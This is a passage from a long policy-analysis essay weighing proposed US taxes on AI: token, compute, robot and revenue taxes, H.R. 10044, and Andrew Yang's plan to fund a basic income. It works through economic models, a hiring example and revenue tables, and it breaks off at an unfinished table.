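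The token measure matters less than the bill's supporters suggest. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a policy-tracking service, the 2% rate applies to the fair market value of the tokens a company processes. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from AI and its tokens are also worth $10 billion. The tax would be $200 million by the token measure and $300 million by the revenue measure, so the company would pay $300 million. The token measure produces the larger amount only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen if the company gave away a lot of AI for free. If its tokens were worth $20 billion and its revenue were still $10 billion, it would pay $400 million.

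Casar said in the interview on TaxProf Blog that taxing the higher of the token and revenue measures would stop companies from escaping the tax "by rapidly changing the definition of a token". The revenue measure alone would also prevent that. The token measure is more useful for taxing AI that companies give away or underprice. In those cases the Treasury would have to decide what a free answer is worth, perhaps based on what competitors charge for a similar one, and companies would have a strong incentive to dispute the figure.

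The revenue measure also includes certain transactions between related companies. Without that rule, a technology company could set up a subsidiary to run its AI, buy the service from the subsidiary for almost nothing, and sell its own products at full price.

The rates would rise with unemployment. The bill uses a measure called U-4, which counts the unemployed plus people who have given up looking because they think no work is available. The starting rates apply while U-4 is 5% or lower, and both rates go up above that. If a banking crisis put millions of people out of work, AI companies would pay more even if AI had nothing to do with it, unless the Treasury used its power to suspend or adjust the tax in an emergency. The trigger could also miss some of the harm, because U-4 leaves out many people who stop looking for work, including those who go back to school or retire early.

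The House sent the bill to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, and neither chamber has voted on it. Ro Khanna of California became its fourth sponsor two weeks after Casar introduced it. All four sponsors are Democrats, and Republicans control the House. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. It would start covering AI transactions a year after enactment. Even if it had become law the day Casar introduced it, it would not have applied until August 2027, the month by which Yang expects millions of office jobs to be lost.

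### AI that nobody sells

A 3% tax on sales would collect nothing from a company's use of its own model. If Google has its model write code that Google's programmers used to write, there is no sale to tax. H.R. 10044 might cover this use. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026) describes a company as subject to the tax if it develops such a model, even if it doesn't sell access to it. Google could then owe 2% of the market value of the tokens it used itself, if the Treasury counted them as tokens processed.

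Open-weight models are harder to tax because their developers publish the files needed to run them, and anyone can download those files. The accounting firm could run one on its own computer to reconcile the accounts, and no AI or cloud provider would bill it. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) says the company using the model would pay the tax in such cases if it used the model to reduce workforce costs.

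That rule turns part of the token tax into a robot tax, whose main problem is that somebody has to decide why a company is using the software. The decision is easy when a firm fires its bookkeeper the day it installs the software. But a firm that doesn't replace a retiring bookkeeper, or that grows for three years without hiring a second one, can say it bought the software to improve its service.

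Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, so governments know who can run powerful models privately, and research into chips that can verify how their owners use them. A register might work for a bank with thousands of chips, but probably not for an accounting firm with one ordinary computer. It would also give governments a new way to watch what people do with their machines. The defense entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects to this, according to Wossnig's summary of the debate.

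Large companies would benefit most from this gap. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, argues that a flat tax on tokens would entrench them because they can run their own models and negotiate discounts. Discounts wouldn't reduce a fixed tax, since a company would owe 30 cents per million tokens whatever it paid for them. But a company that ran its own models would avoid both a fixed tax and a percentage tax. An equipment tax has an advantage here because a bank that buys its own chips would pay it just as Amazon would.

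### Moving abroad

How easily a company can escape an AI tax by leaving the country depends on whether the tax is based on where the company, its servers or its customers are. Suppose the United States charged American AI companies 3% on everything they sold. If an American company and a French company each sold a customer in Chicago one million tokens for $10, the American company would owe 30 cents and the French company would owe nothing, so the tax would favor the French company. This is why Friedman calls a tax on domestic providers a subsidy for foreign ones.

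Taxing sales based on where the customer is would mostly solve this problem. Both companies would then owe 30 cents on the sale in Chicago, and neither would owe the United States anything on a sale in Paris. The American company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its headquarters to Ireland, because its customers would still be in Chicago. The Treasury would have to collect from companies with no American office, but there are precedents. European countries require foreign sellers of digital services to collect their VAT, and American states have been able to require out-of-state retailers to collect sales tax since a 2018 Supreme Court decision. Large companies generally comply because they don't want to lose the market, but an obscure website selling cheap tokens from overseas might not.

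Equipment and computing time are easier to move abroad. A company can't easily move an existing data center to Canada, but it can build its next one there. A heavy American tax on chips might therefore lead companies to build data centers abroad while Americans kept using the same models.

Wossnig comes to a similar conclusion with a simulation of countries that import AI, such as Britain. In the model, most of the AI's lasting profit leaves the country as a license fee to its foreign owner. Taxes on robots, compute and tokens largely miss that money, while a tax on revenue earned inside the country reaches it. The result depends on assumptions about who owns the AI and how much profit it makes, so it is a better guide to how the taxes work than to how much they would raise. It is less relevant to the United States, where many of the owners live, but it still gives Yang another reason to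 prefer taxing revenue to the other three.

An American tax on AI revenue from American customers would complicate diplomacy because it would look a lot like the foreign taxes on digital revenue that the United States has been fighting. Several European countries already have such taxes, and the United States has threatened them with tariffs because most of the companies that pay are American. Irwin and colleagues suggest that smaller countries adopt token taxes together so that the United States and China can't pressure them one at a time.

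### Would a tax let China win?

Opponents worry that the tax would slow the development of better American models. Yang answers that the last dollar spent won't decide the race, and for a tax of 3% he is probably right. Anthropic's operating costs were about $17.6 billion in the third quarter, and the tax would have been $510 million. If the company had paid the tax out of its own budget, and its progress were proportional to its spending, it would have lost about 11 days of progress over a year. It could lose less by raising prices, or more if it had to cut its most promising research. In either case, the delay seems unlikely to decide a contest between two countries.

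That defense works because the tax is small. At a rate high enough to save the bookkeeper's job, AI developers would lose either far more than 3% of their budgets or most of their customers. It would be hard for Yang to truthfully tell people worried about China that AI companies would barely notice the tax while also telling workers that the same rate would save millions of jobs.

His other point, that American and Chinese AI are separating into two ecosystems, is weaker for open-weight models than for paid services. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that anyone can download. An American firm can use one without buying anything from China, and a tax on paid AI would make that slightly more attractive. Few firms would switch because of a 3% tax alone, but more might if a fixed tax had grown to 30% of the price.

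Critics also worry that a tax would slow the adoption of AI by other American businesses, which Yang's reply doesn't address. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on business, calls it "foolish" to design policies that slow adoption. It points to Japan, where slow adoption of software was one of several causes of stagnation after 1990. Japan's experience is relevant, but it is weak evidence against a 3% tax on a product whose price can fall by 90% in a year or two. It is a more serious argument against a tax that rises steeply with unemployment, as the one in H.R. 10044 could.

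Casar accepts that his tax might slow adoption by big companies and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", because workers would have more time to adapt. He rejects the comparison with China, calling it a race to the bottom that workers in both countries would lose. His answer is more consistent than Yang's, since a tax meant to protect jobs has to slow something down. But he doesn't estimate how much growth the country would give up for the extra time, or how far American companies could fall behind Chinese competitors that pay no such tax.

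## Would taxing AI instead of labor preserve jobs?

Yang's third premise is that taxing AI instead of labor would preserve jobs. A tax on AI would make software more expensive to use, and a tax cut on labor would make people cheaper to employ. In his March newsletter, Yang wrote that the swap would please both workers and employers. He told CNBC that the country would want to "shore up labor in every quarter," according to Angelo. The labor tax cut could do more for jobs than the AI tax.

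His reasoning resembles the case for a cigarette tax, which makes cigarettes more expensive so that people smoke less. By the same logic, firms would hire fewer workers if taxes made them more expensive, and would buy too many machines if the government taxed machines lightly. How well this describes the United States depends on how much its taxes on labor and machines differ.

### The tax gap between workers and machines

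The best-known estimate comes from Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* They measured the gap that taxes create between what a firm pays for a worker and what the worker receives, and the equivalent gap between what a firm pays for a machine and what the investors who finance it receive. For workers with ordinary incomes, they combined a 15.3% payroll tax (employer and employee halves together) with an average income tax of about 10%. They also counted part of employers' spending on health insurance and pensions as a tax, because workers seem to value a dollar of benefits at about 65 cents.

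| | Effective tax rate |
|---|---|
| Labor | 25.5% |
| Labor, counting the public benefits people lose by working | 33.5% |
| Equipment and software, 2000 | about 20% |
| Equipment and software, 2010s | about 10% |
| Equipment and software, after the 2017 tax law | about 5% |

About half of the fall from 20% to 10% came from laws that let companies deduct equipment sooner. The 2017 law introduced the full immediate write-off that Congress made permanent in 2025, so today's rate is probably closer to 5% than to the 10% the three economists used in most of their calculations.

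In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the best tax rates are about 18% on labor and 27% on capital. Moving to those rates from 2010s rates would raise employment by 4.02%. Today that would be about 6.6 million jobs, which is consistent with Yang's "millions". However, the model doesn't separate new jobs from longer hours, and part of the gain comes from people choosing to work more when they keep more of their pay, which does little for someone who wants a job and can't find one. The model also assumes that the labor market has problems besides taxes and the capital market has none. When Acemoglu and colleagues assumed equally large problems in both markets, the gains were about half as big.

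Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who studied young workers' payroll records, makes a simpler version of the argument. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) summarizes his point that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Like Yang, Brynjolfsson favors correcting that imbalance, but he thinks this could work better than a new tax on computing, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026).

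Bill Gates originally worried more about lost revenue. In an interview (World Economic Forum, 2017), he pointed out that the government collects income and Social Security taxes on a factory worker's $50,000. According to Pringle (2026), he returned to the subject in an essay this August. Gates now stresses that an employer pays payroll tax on a new hire but can usually write off a robot immediately. He wants to tax AI tokens as well as robots, and expects this to slow the move away from human labor "a little". The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who disagrees with most of Gates's other proposals, supports the robot tax for the same reason.

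Gates's comparison applies better to robots than to chatbots. A firm that subscribes to a chatbot deducts the fee as it pays, just as it deducts wages. The company that owns the servers gets the write-off, which is worth only 2 or 3% of their price. For most office jobs, the payroll tax therefore accounts for more of the tax gap between workers and AI.

Michel doubts that there is much of a gap. He points out that companies already deduct wages in full, so an immediate deduction for equipment treats the two equally. He also cites a Treasury estimate that the average federal tax on labor is 17%, and estimates by the economist Kyle Pomerleau that put most taxes on investment between the mid-20s and mid-30s. But average rates on investment include the tax on very profitable projects. When a firm is unsure whether to automate, the project will usually barely pay for itself, and the immediate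 deduction removes most of the tax on such a project. Michel is right about equal deductions, but he accepts that employers still owe payroll tax on workers and not on machines.

### One hiring decision

Suppose a firm can hire an analyst for $80,000 a year or use AI that does the work equally well. The employer's half of the payroll tax is 7.65%, or $6,120, so the analyst costs $86,120 before benefits. The firm will choose the AI if it costs less than that.

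| Policy | Cost of the analyst | The firm chooses AI if its price is below |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $86,120 | $86,120 |
| 3% tax on AI | $86,120 | about $83,610 |
| No employer payroll tax | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Both changes | $80,000 | about $77,670 |

A 3% tax on AI changes the firm's decision only if the AI costs between about $83,610 and $86,120. If the AI costs $84,000, for example, the tax raises that to $86,520, so the firm hires the analyst. Ending the employer's payroll tax would change the decision if the AI costs between $80,000 and $86,120, a range more than twice as wide.

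If the AI costs $10,000, neither change makes the analyst cheaper. The AI tax adds $300, and the firm still saves nearly $76,000 by not hiring. If the payroll tax were also removed, the firm would save almost $70,000. An AI tax alone would have to exceed 760% to make the analyst cheaper.

The price of AI also keeps falling, so a small tax would mostly just delay job losses. If the price of AI that can do the analyst's job halves every year, it falls from $86,120 to $83,610 in about 16 days, which is how long a 3% tax would delay the analyst's replacement. Ending the payroll tax would delay it by about 39 days, and a two-year delay would take an AI tax of 300%. If the price fell by only 10% a year, the 3% tax would delay the replacement by a little over three months.

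Yang also wants to tax AI instead of labor, so the AI tax would have to pay for the cut in labor taxes. Michel cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year. A 3% tax on all of it would raise $42 billion. Americans earn roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so the $42 billion would pay for a payroll tax cut of about a third of a percentage point. The analyst would cost about $260 less to employ, and no money would be left for a basic income.

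The example suggests that a modest tax would preserve few jobs if Yang's forecast is right. If AI is about to eliminate office jobs as quickly as he expects, it must be far cheaper than the people who do them, so the tax won't change what firms do. The tax works best when AI is only slightly cheaper than workers, but job losses should be slower in that case anyway.

### When AI makes workers worth hiring

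Sometimes AI helps the analyst instead of replacing them. Suppose the analyst uses $5,000 of AI a year to serve twice as many clients, and so becomes more valuable to the firm. A 3% tax on that AI would add $150 a year to the cost of employing the analyst. A 50% tax would add $2,500, which would discourage the kind of job the tax was meant to protect. Whether the firm hires more analysts depends on how many new clients its lower prices attract, as with Goldman's interior designers.

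Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish between giving machines tasks that people used to do, which displaces workers, and using more or better machines for tasks that are already automated, which can increase demand for workers. If a firm already uses software to sort invoices, for instance, faster software lets it offer its service more cheaply, and it may then need more people to advise new clients.

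They therefore propose an "automation tax" only on machines that take over tasks people still do nearly as well. If Congress left all other taxes as they were in the 2010s, the best rate would be 10.15%. In the example, the firm would replace the analyst only if the AI cost less than about $77,380. In their model, employment would rise by 1.14%, or close to 1.9 million jobs at today's employment. Output would fall by only 0.1%, because the tax stops only automation that saves very little money.

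The three economists call this "so-so automation". The Tax Foundation discusses the example of a self-checkout machine, which replaces a cashier without making anyone much more productive. The foundation objects that the argument leaves out the useful work a cashier can do elsewhere. This objection is reasonable if other jobs are easy to find, but weaker in a town where the supermarket is the main employer.

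A tax on all AI use is a different policy from this automation tax. In the model, cutting taxes on all equipment between 2000 and the 2010s raised employment by about 1%, because cheaper machines helped some workers more than they hurt others. A general tax on machines, without a tax cut for labor, would reduce employment. The economists got better results by combining a 12.9% automation tax with slightly lower taxes on other equipment.

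This explains why one of them, Pascual Restrepo, opposes a compute tax. He told the Journal that AI already helps with drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and asked, in a remark Albrecht quotes, "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?" Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* similarly objects to treating computing like cigarettes, because every cigarette harms the smoker, while the same AI model can eliminate one job and make another possible.

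Gates wants to avoid this problem with a targeted tax that would spare uses such as making medicine and education cheaper. But a hospital might use one subscription both to help doctors read scans and to replace its billing clerks, and it would have an incentive to attribute most of the cost to reading scans.

### The case against taxing what firms use

The most important theoretical objection comes from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax what people buy and earn, but not the inputs firms use to produce things.

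Suppose labor were untaxed, and the firm could choose between an $80,000 analyst and AI that cost $79,000. A 3% tax would raise the cost of the AI to $81,370, so the firm would hire the analyst. The same work would cost the economy $1,000 more, and the government would collect nothing from the AI tax. A tax on what the firm's customers pay would raise money without changing how the firm does the work.

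The result is correct, but it depends on several assumptions that may not hold here, including that other taxes are already at their best levels. With today's payroll tax, a firm that can buy AI for $84,500 will choose it over an $80,000 analyst, because the analyst costs $86,120 after tax. The payroll tax makes the firm pick the option that is more expensive before tax, and a 3% tax on AI would reverse that choice by raising the price of AI to $87,035. Acemoglu and colleagues make this argument formally. In their model, a separate tax on automation is justified when the tax on labor is too high, but not when labor and capital are both taxed at the right levels.

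The example also assumes that the analyst can find other work worth $80,000. If the alternative is a year of unemployment, the salary overstates what the economy gives up by keeping the analyst in the job. The general result assumes that the government can tax different kinds of workers separately, but the same income tax schedule applies to a bookkeeper whose pay is falling and an engineer whose pay is rising.

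Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply the result to two possible stages of AI development. In the first, AI replaces much of human labor, but people still do most of the consuming. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of what the economy makes and use a growing share of it themselves. They classify the proposed taxes as follows:

| Tax | What it falls on | When it would suit the economy |
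|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Capital | Mainly the second stage |
| Robot tax | Capital | Mainly the second stage |
| Token tax on consumers | Consumption | The first stage |
| Token tax on businesses | An input to production | Not in the first stage |

The last row shows the business exemption that Yang would have to reject. Korinek and Lockwood would switch to taxing AI capital directly only in the second stage, when a tax on human consumption would miss too much of the economy. In a simple version of their model, the best rate on that capital is about 4% a year.

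In an article for Brookings, the two economists compared a compute tax now with "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Steel went into railways, bridges and machines, so a tax on it would have made all of them more expensive. The comparison assumes that AI's main effect is to make the economy more productive, and that the government can raise its money some other way. The second assumption is harder to defend in the United States, which has no national consumption tax. Steel also created large numbers of jobs in mills and on railways, so the comparison fails if AI mainly replaces office workers without creating much new work for them.

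Albrecht, an economist who writes the newsletter Economic Forces, accepts that a compute tax would slow automation but argues that workers would pay for it. If investors can easily put their money elsewhere, a tax on data centers means fewer are built. Workers then have worse tools, produce less and earn less. His argument requires the supply of capital to respond strongly to taxes. Many theories assume that it responds without limit, but Acemoglu and colleagues use an estimate of 0.65, meaning that when investors keep 1% more of their return, the supply of capital rises by 0.65%. At that rate, investors would bear a good part of the tax. Albrecht's argument is stronger for a tax on data centers, which companies can build abroad, than for a tax on sales to American customers.

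Albrecht also considers whether the government should subsidize computing. When one firm learns to make chips or models more cheaply, other firms can benefit without paying for it, so the first firm may invest too little. But he is skeptical of arguments like this and admits that Nvidia may keep most of the benefit of its own learning. He uses the argument mainly to show that economists can't assume a tax is needed.

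The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, is more confident that AI won't cause mass unemployment. Ostertag (2026) writes in ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that at most about 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. That estimate dates from 2017, well before ChatGPT, and 8% of today's jobs would still be about 13 million. Her argument depends on the people who lose those jobs finding new ones. Workers displaced by earlier technologies generally did, though sometimes slowly and at lower pay.

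Ostertag also worries about productivity. The Congressional Budget Office expected output per worker to grow by only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, whereas it grew by more than 3% in some years of the 1960s. A tax that kept firms from using AI could slow that growth further. A 3% tax would probably reduce it only slightly, for the same reason that it would save few jobs.

Her other main argument is about the tax base. Workers receive about 57% of national income, and ITIF calculates that this share would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Historically, the share has fallen by about 0.1% a year. This is a good answer to the fear that federal revenue is about to collapse, but revenue can keep growing while many office workers lose their jobs.

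ITIF (2020) called the MIT research on taxes and automation a "neo-Luddite reaction" and warned that higher taxes on machinery would lower wage growth. The label is unfair because the economists' preferred reform doesn't include a special tax on automation.

### The case for slowing automation

Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize with Acemoglu, called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation. His reasoning is that people adjust more easily to slow changes than to fast ones, so the tax could make sense even if AI isn't harmful in the long run.

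If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5% of the workers in an occupation retire each year. A firm could shrink its staff at that rate without dismissing anyone, and young people could choose other careers. If the occupation instead shrinks by 20% in two years, many people in their forties and fifties will lose jobs they have spent decades learning to do. To slow the decline to the rate of retirement, a tax would have to delay automation by years, but 3% produces a delay of only 16 days in the example.

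In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) model an economy in which older workers in routine jobs can no longer change occupations, while young people can still choose which skills to learn. In the model, the best policy is to tax robots until the current routine workers have retired, and then stop. The tax raises these workers' pay by making robots more expensive. A permanent tax would encourage young people to train for jobs that machines could do more cheaply.

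The best tax rate on robots is lower when the government can help routine workers more precisely in other ways. The best rate was as high as 30% in an earlier version of the model, which limited the government to a simple income tax schedule and a flat tax on robots.

The model of Guerreiro and colleagues fits office workers in their fifties better than the people AI seems to be affecting first. Research so far has mostly found firms hiring fewer recent graduates, who have decades left to learn other work. In the model, the tax should end because young people like these can do so. The case for the tax would be stronger if Yang turned out to be right that companies will fire mid-career workers next.

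Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* arrives at a lower rate. They weigh how much having slightly fewer robots would narrow the gap between high and low earners against the lost production. Under current American income taxes, this gives a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, or $1,000 to $3,700 on a $100,000 robot.

Yang's 3% falls inside this range by coincidence. Costinot and Werning's rate applies to the value of robots and is meant to reduce inequality, not to preserve a particular number of jobs. They based it on evidence about industrial robots, which mostly affected factory workers. AI could reduce the pay of lawyers and programmers. If that narrowed the gap between high and low earners, Costinot and Werning's reason for the tax would disappear.

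Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax rate on robots may fall as automation continues, even if inequality grows. A wider pay gap is a reason to reduce inequality, but it doesn't necessarily make a robot tax better at doing so.

The three models that support some kind of tax have quite different conditions:

| Model | Tax | When the model justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 10.15% on automating tasks people do nearly as well | The government leaves its other taxes on labor and capital unchanged |
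| Guerreiro and colleagues | Temporary, up to 30% in an earlier version | Current routine workers can't change occupation |
| Costinot and Werning | 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value | Robots increase inequality and income taxes stay as they are |

None of these is a tax on all use of AI.

Despite their steel comparison, Korinek and Lockwood discuss a further argument for taxing AI. Work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggests that a tax on technology that replaces workers could lead companies to develop technology that helps workers instead. The tax could then be useful even if it saved few jobs at first, because its main benefit would come from later inventions. But it would have to distinguish between the two kinds of technology. It would also stop working once AI had made most human labor nearly worthless, because there would be little human work left for technology to help with.

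Another argument for the tax concerns the lost spending that Yang says causes layoffs to spread. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes work by Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that firms ignore this lost spending when they automate and that a tax could make them take it into account. This assumes that nobody else makes up for the missing spending. The firm's customers may spend what they save from lower prices, its owners may spend some of the profit, and the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates. The argument is therefore most convincing in a deep recession, or if the gains go mainly to people who save them.

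Governments have very little experience with taxes like these. The usual example is South Korea, which reduced a tax break for investment in automation. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that this may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. That gives some support for removing tax breaks for machines, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of a new tax on software that firms buy by subscription.

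### Lower payroll taxes, equal treatment and wage insurance

Gates admits that a tax on machines would be inefficient, but he replies to critics that a country growing richer from AI can afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. That may be true, but the country would still want as much employment as it could get for the money.

Acemoglu and colleagues compared the equipment tax cuts made between 2000 and the mid-2010s with other reforms that would have cost the government the same amount. The figures show the changes from the 2000 tax system:

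| Reform | Rise in employment | Cost per added job |
|---|---|---|
| The actual equipment tax cuts | 1.01% | $162,851 |
| Equipment tax cuts with an automation tax | 2.43% | $67,316 |
| A cut in labor taxes | 3.56% | $45,954 |
| Lower labor taxes and higher equipment taxes | 5.06% | $32,378 |

A labor tax cut alone added more than three times as many jobs as the equipment tax cuts, at about a quarter of the cost per job, which is the best support for the "stop taxing labor" half of Yang's plan. The last reform looks most like his swap, but it would raise the tax on capital in general to about 27%, which is much broader than a 3% tax on AI.

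Lower payroll taxes may not lead firms to hire. Michel notes that economists generally expect workers to bear the employer's half of the tax through lower pay. If so, ending it would gradually raise the analyst's salary until the firm was again paying about $86,120. The analyst would be better off, but the firm would have as much reason to use AI as before. In a 1997 study of a large payroll tax cut in Chile, Jonathan Gruber found that pay rose but employment did not.

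The result was different in Sweden, which cut the employer's payroll tax for young workers from about 31% to 15%. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found in 2019 that youth employment rose by two to three percentage points, while young workers' pay didn't rise relative to slightly older workers' pay. This is useful evidence for the United States, where firms that adopt AI seem to be cutting back mainly on beginners. But Sweden's cut was about twice as large as the entire payroll tax that American employers pay, so a similar policy in the United States might have a smaller effect.

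In the debate about robots, Marginal Revolution (2017), an economics blog, pointed out another advantage of a targeted cut over an AI tax. A tax that makes robots more expensive won't necessarily lead employers to hire Americans instead. A company that gives up its customer service chatbot might open a call center in the Philippines. A company benefits from a payroll tax cut or wage subsidy only if it employs someone in the United States.

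Congress could also tax labor and equipment more equally by raising taxes on equipment, but this could lose some of the jobs that come with investment. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of the faster equipment deductions, which found that employment was 2% higher in counties that benefited a lot than in those that benefited little. A narrower reform would end the subsidy for machines bought with borrowed money, whose tax rate is about minus 4% under the economists' formula. That would be easier to defend than a new tax on AI, although it would leave the payroll tax unchanged.

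Wage insurance helps people after they lose their jobs. Suppose the analyst loses the $80,000 job and can find only one that pays $56,000. Insurance that covered half the difference would pay $12,000 a year for a limited time. Unlike unemployment benefits, it pays people only once they are working again, so it encourages them to accept a new job sooner.

The United States has tried wage insurance on a small scale for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade. The program paid up to $10,000 over two years and stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit, and found in 2024 that those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The extra taxes they paid and the unemployment benefits they didn't need covered the program's cost. Those workers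 were competing with imports, and wage insurance would help less if AI eliminated jobs in most occupations at once. But it could help the analyst even when the AI costs $10,000 and neither of Yang's tax changes would save the job.

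## Could the tax pay for a basic income, and should it?

Yang hasn't said how large a basic income he now wants, so the obvious figure to test is the $1,000 a month he promised in 2020 as the Freedom Dividend. Paying $12,000 a year to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $3.24 trillion, or roughly a tenth of GDP. Limiting the payments to citizens, as the Freedom Dividend did, would cut the cost to about $2.9 trillion.

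A 3% tax on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $3 billion, which is $11 a year for each adult. Funding the whole basic income at that rate would require $108 trillion of AI revenue, more than three times the annual output of the United States.

Supporters of a basic income often argue that its gross cost is misleading. If an income tax funds the payments, a lawyer who earns $300,000 receives $12,000 but pays more than that in extra tax, so the lawyer's payment costs the government nothing. This argument partly applied to the Freedom Dividend, because big spenders would have returned some of the money through the VAT. It doesn't apply to a basic income funded by a tax on AI companies, because the lawyer would keep nearly the whole $12,000. Savings on welfare would offset only a little of the cost.

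### How much AI revenue there is to tax

Whether the tax could pay for a basic income depends heavily on what counts as AI revenue. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four well-known estimates for 2025. The lowest, $37 billion, is what American businesses spent on generative AI. The highest, $1.478 trillion, is the research firm Gartner's forecast of all AI spending worldwide. Gartner's figure includes servers and AI-ready phones, which a tax on AI services wouldn't reach.

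A better starting point is AI companies' revenue from selling AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August and cited an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion. Anthropic's annual rate had reached $81 billion by the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November (Landymore, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). If every other company's revenue has stayed the same since August, the market is now worth about $225 billion a year.

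That figure is probably too high for a tax estimate. It is a "run rate", meaning a recent month or so of sales projected over a full year, but a tax office can collect only on sales that companies have made. Anthropic booked $17 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI booked $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At that pace, the two would earn $108 billion in a year, not $131 billion. The $225 billion also includes sales to customers worldwide, so a tax on sales to Americans would cover only part of it.

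The table is therefore favorable to Yang. It assumes that the government could tax every sale and that customers would buy just as much AI after the tax. The last two columns use the optimistic $1.4 trillion projection of AI spending that Michel cites, which is about as broad a tax base as possible.

| Tax rate | Raised from $225 billion | Per adult, per year | Raised from $1.4 trillion | Per adult, per year |
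|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $6.75 billion | $25 | $42 billion | $156 |
| 10% | $22.5 billion | $83 | $140 billion | $519 |
| 50% | $112.5 billion | $417 | $700 billion | $2,593 |
| 100% | $225 billion | $833 | $1.4 trillion | $5,185 |

Yang was right that a 3% tax could quickly raise billions, but a basic income would cost trillions. Even all the revenue of the world's generative AI companies wouldn't cover one month of payments.

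### Waiting for AI to grow

Korinek takes the threat to jobs seriously, but he told The Wall Street Journal that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money" without making a significant impact. Albrecht, who quotes him, adds that a small tax base requires a high rate, and that a tax's economic damage grows with the square of its rate. A 3% tax stops only purchases that were barely worth making, but a 30% tax also stops purchases that were clearly worth making, so it does about 100 times as much damage while raising at most ten times as much money.

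The best reply to Korinek is that AI revenue may not stay small. OpenAI and Anthropic together tripled their revenue in 2024, more than quadrupled it in 2025, and had multiplied it by another 3.5 by August 2026. According to You and Bye, if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the current world economy in about six years. A 3% tax could fund $1,000 a month at roughly the same point, because it would require $108 trillion in AI revenue, which is not far short of the world's current output.

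You and Bye call their own calculation "very naive" and don't offer it as a forecast. In their more modest scenario, the two companies pass $300 billion a year by August 2027 and the models then stop improving, but AI still eventually becomes a trillion-dollar industry. A 3% tax on $1 trillion would pay each adult $111 a year.

Growth has also slowed since they wrote. OpenAI's annual rate was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Anthropic's rate rose from $65 billion to $81 billion between the end of July and the end of October. At that pace it would still more than double in a year, but it had more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. OpenAI told the Journal that its advertising business was growing rapidly, but that growth might not increase what a tax on AI revenue raises unless Congress decided that chatbot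 advertising counts.

If AI grew to the size of today's world economy, the United States could probably afford a basic income, but it wouldn't need a special tax on AI to fund one. A country that rich could raise the money by taxing corporate profits, capital gains or consumption. Fast growth is therefore a better reason to expect a basic income to become affordable than to fund it with a 3% tax on AI.

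### Ending taxes on labor as well

Yang also wants to stop taxing labor, which would cost about as much as the basic income. Ramzanali, drawing on Korinek and Lockwood, puts taxes on labor at about three-quarters of federal tax revenue, or roughly $3.9 trillion a year. The table shows how much AI revenue would have to be taxed at 3% to replace different shares of that amount.

| What the AI tax would fund | Cost per year | AI revenue needed at 3% |
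|---|---|---|
| No income tax for the bottom half of earners | About $0.08 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| No payroll tax for employers | About $0.9 trillion | $30 trillion |
| No individual income tax | $2.6 trillion | $87 trillion |
| No federal taxes on labor at all | About $3.9 trillion | $130 trillion |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | $3.24 trillion | $108 trillion |

The income tax row somewhat overstates the cost of no longer taxing labor, because part of the $2.6 trillion comes from dividends and capital gains. But even the cheapest change in the table would require about 12 times today's AI revenue.

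Yang also told the Journal that he wants the money from an AI tax to go directly to ordinary people instead of into the government's general funds, according to PYMNTS. That makes the swap harder. If all the AI money goes out in checks, none of it can replace the taxes on labor that pay for existing programs, so Congress would have to borrow, cut spending or raise some other tax.

### A tax that works would shrink its own revenue

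Reason Foundation separates people who want a compute tax to slow AI down from people who want it to fund a basic income, and puts Yang in the second group. By his own account, he belongs in both. A low tax can slow AI a little and raise some money for a basic income, but the two goals conflict more as the rate rises.

This example assumes that doubling the price of AI would cut its use to a quarter of its previous level, and that AI companies would pass the whole tax on to customers. Sales before the tax are $225 billion. Nobody knows how customers would respond, but these assumptions make it possible to work out the effect of each tax rate.

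| Tax rate | Fall in AI use | Revenue | Per adult, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
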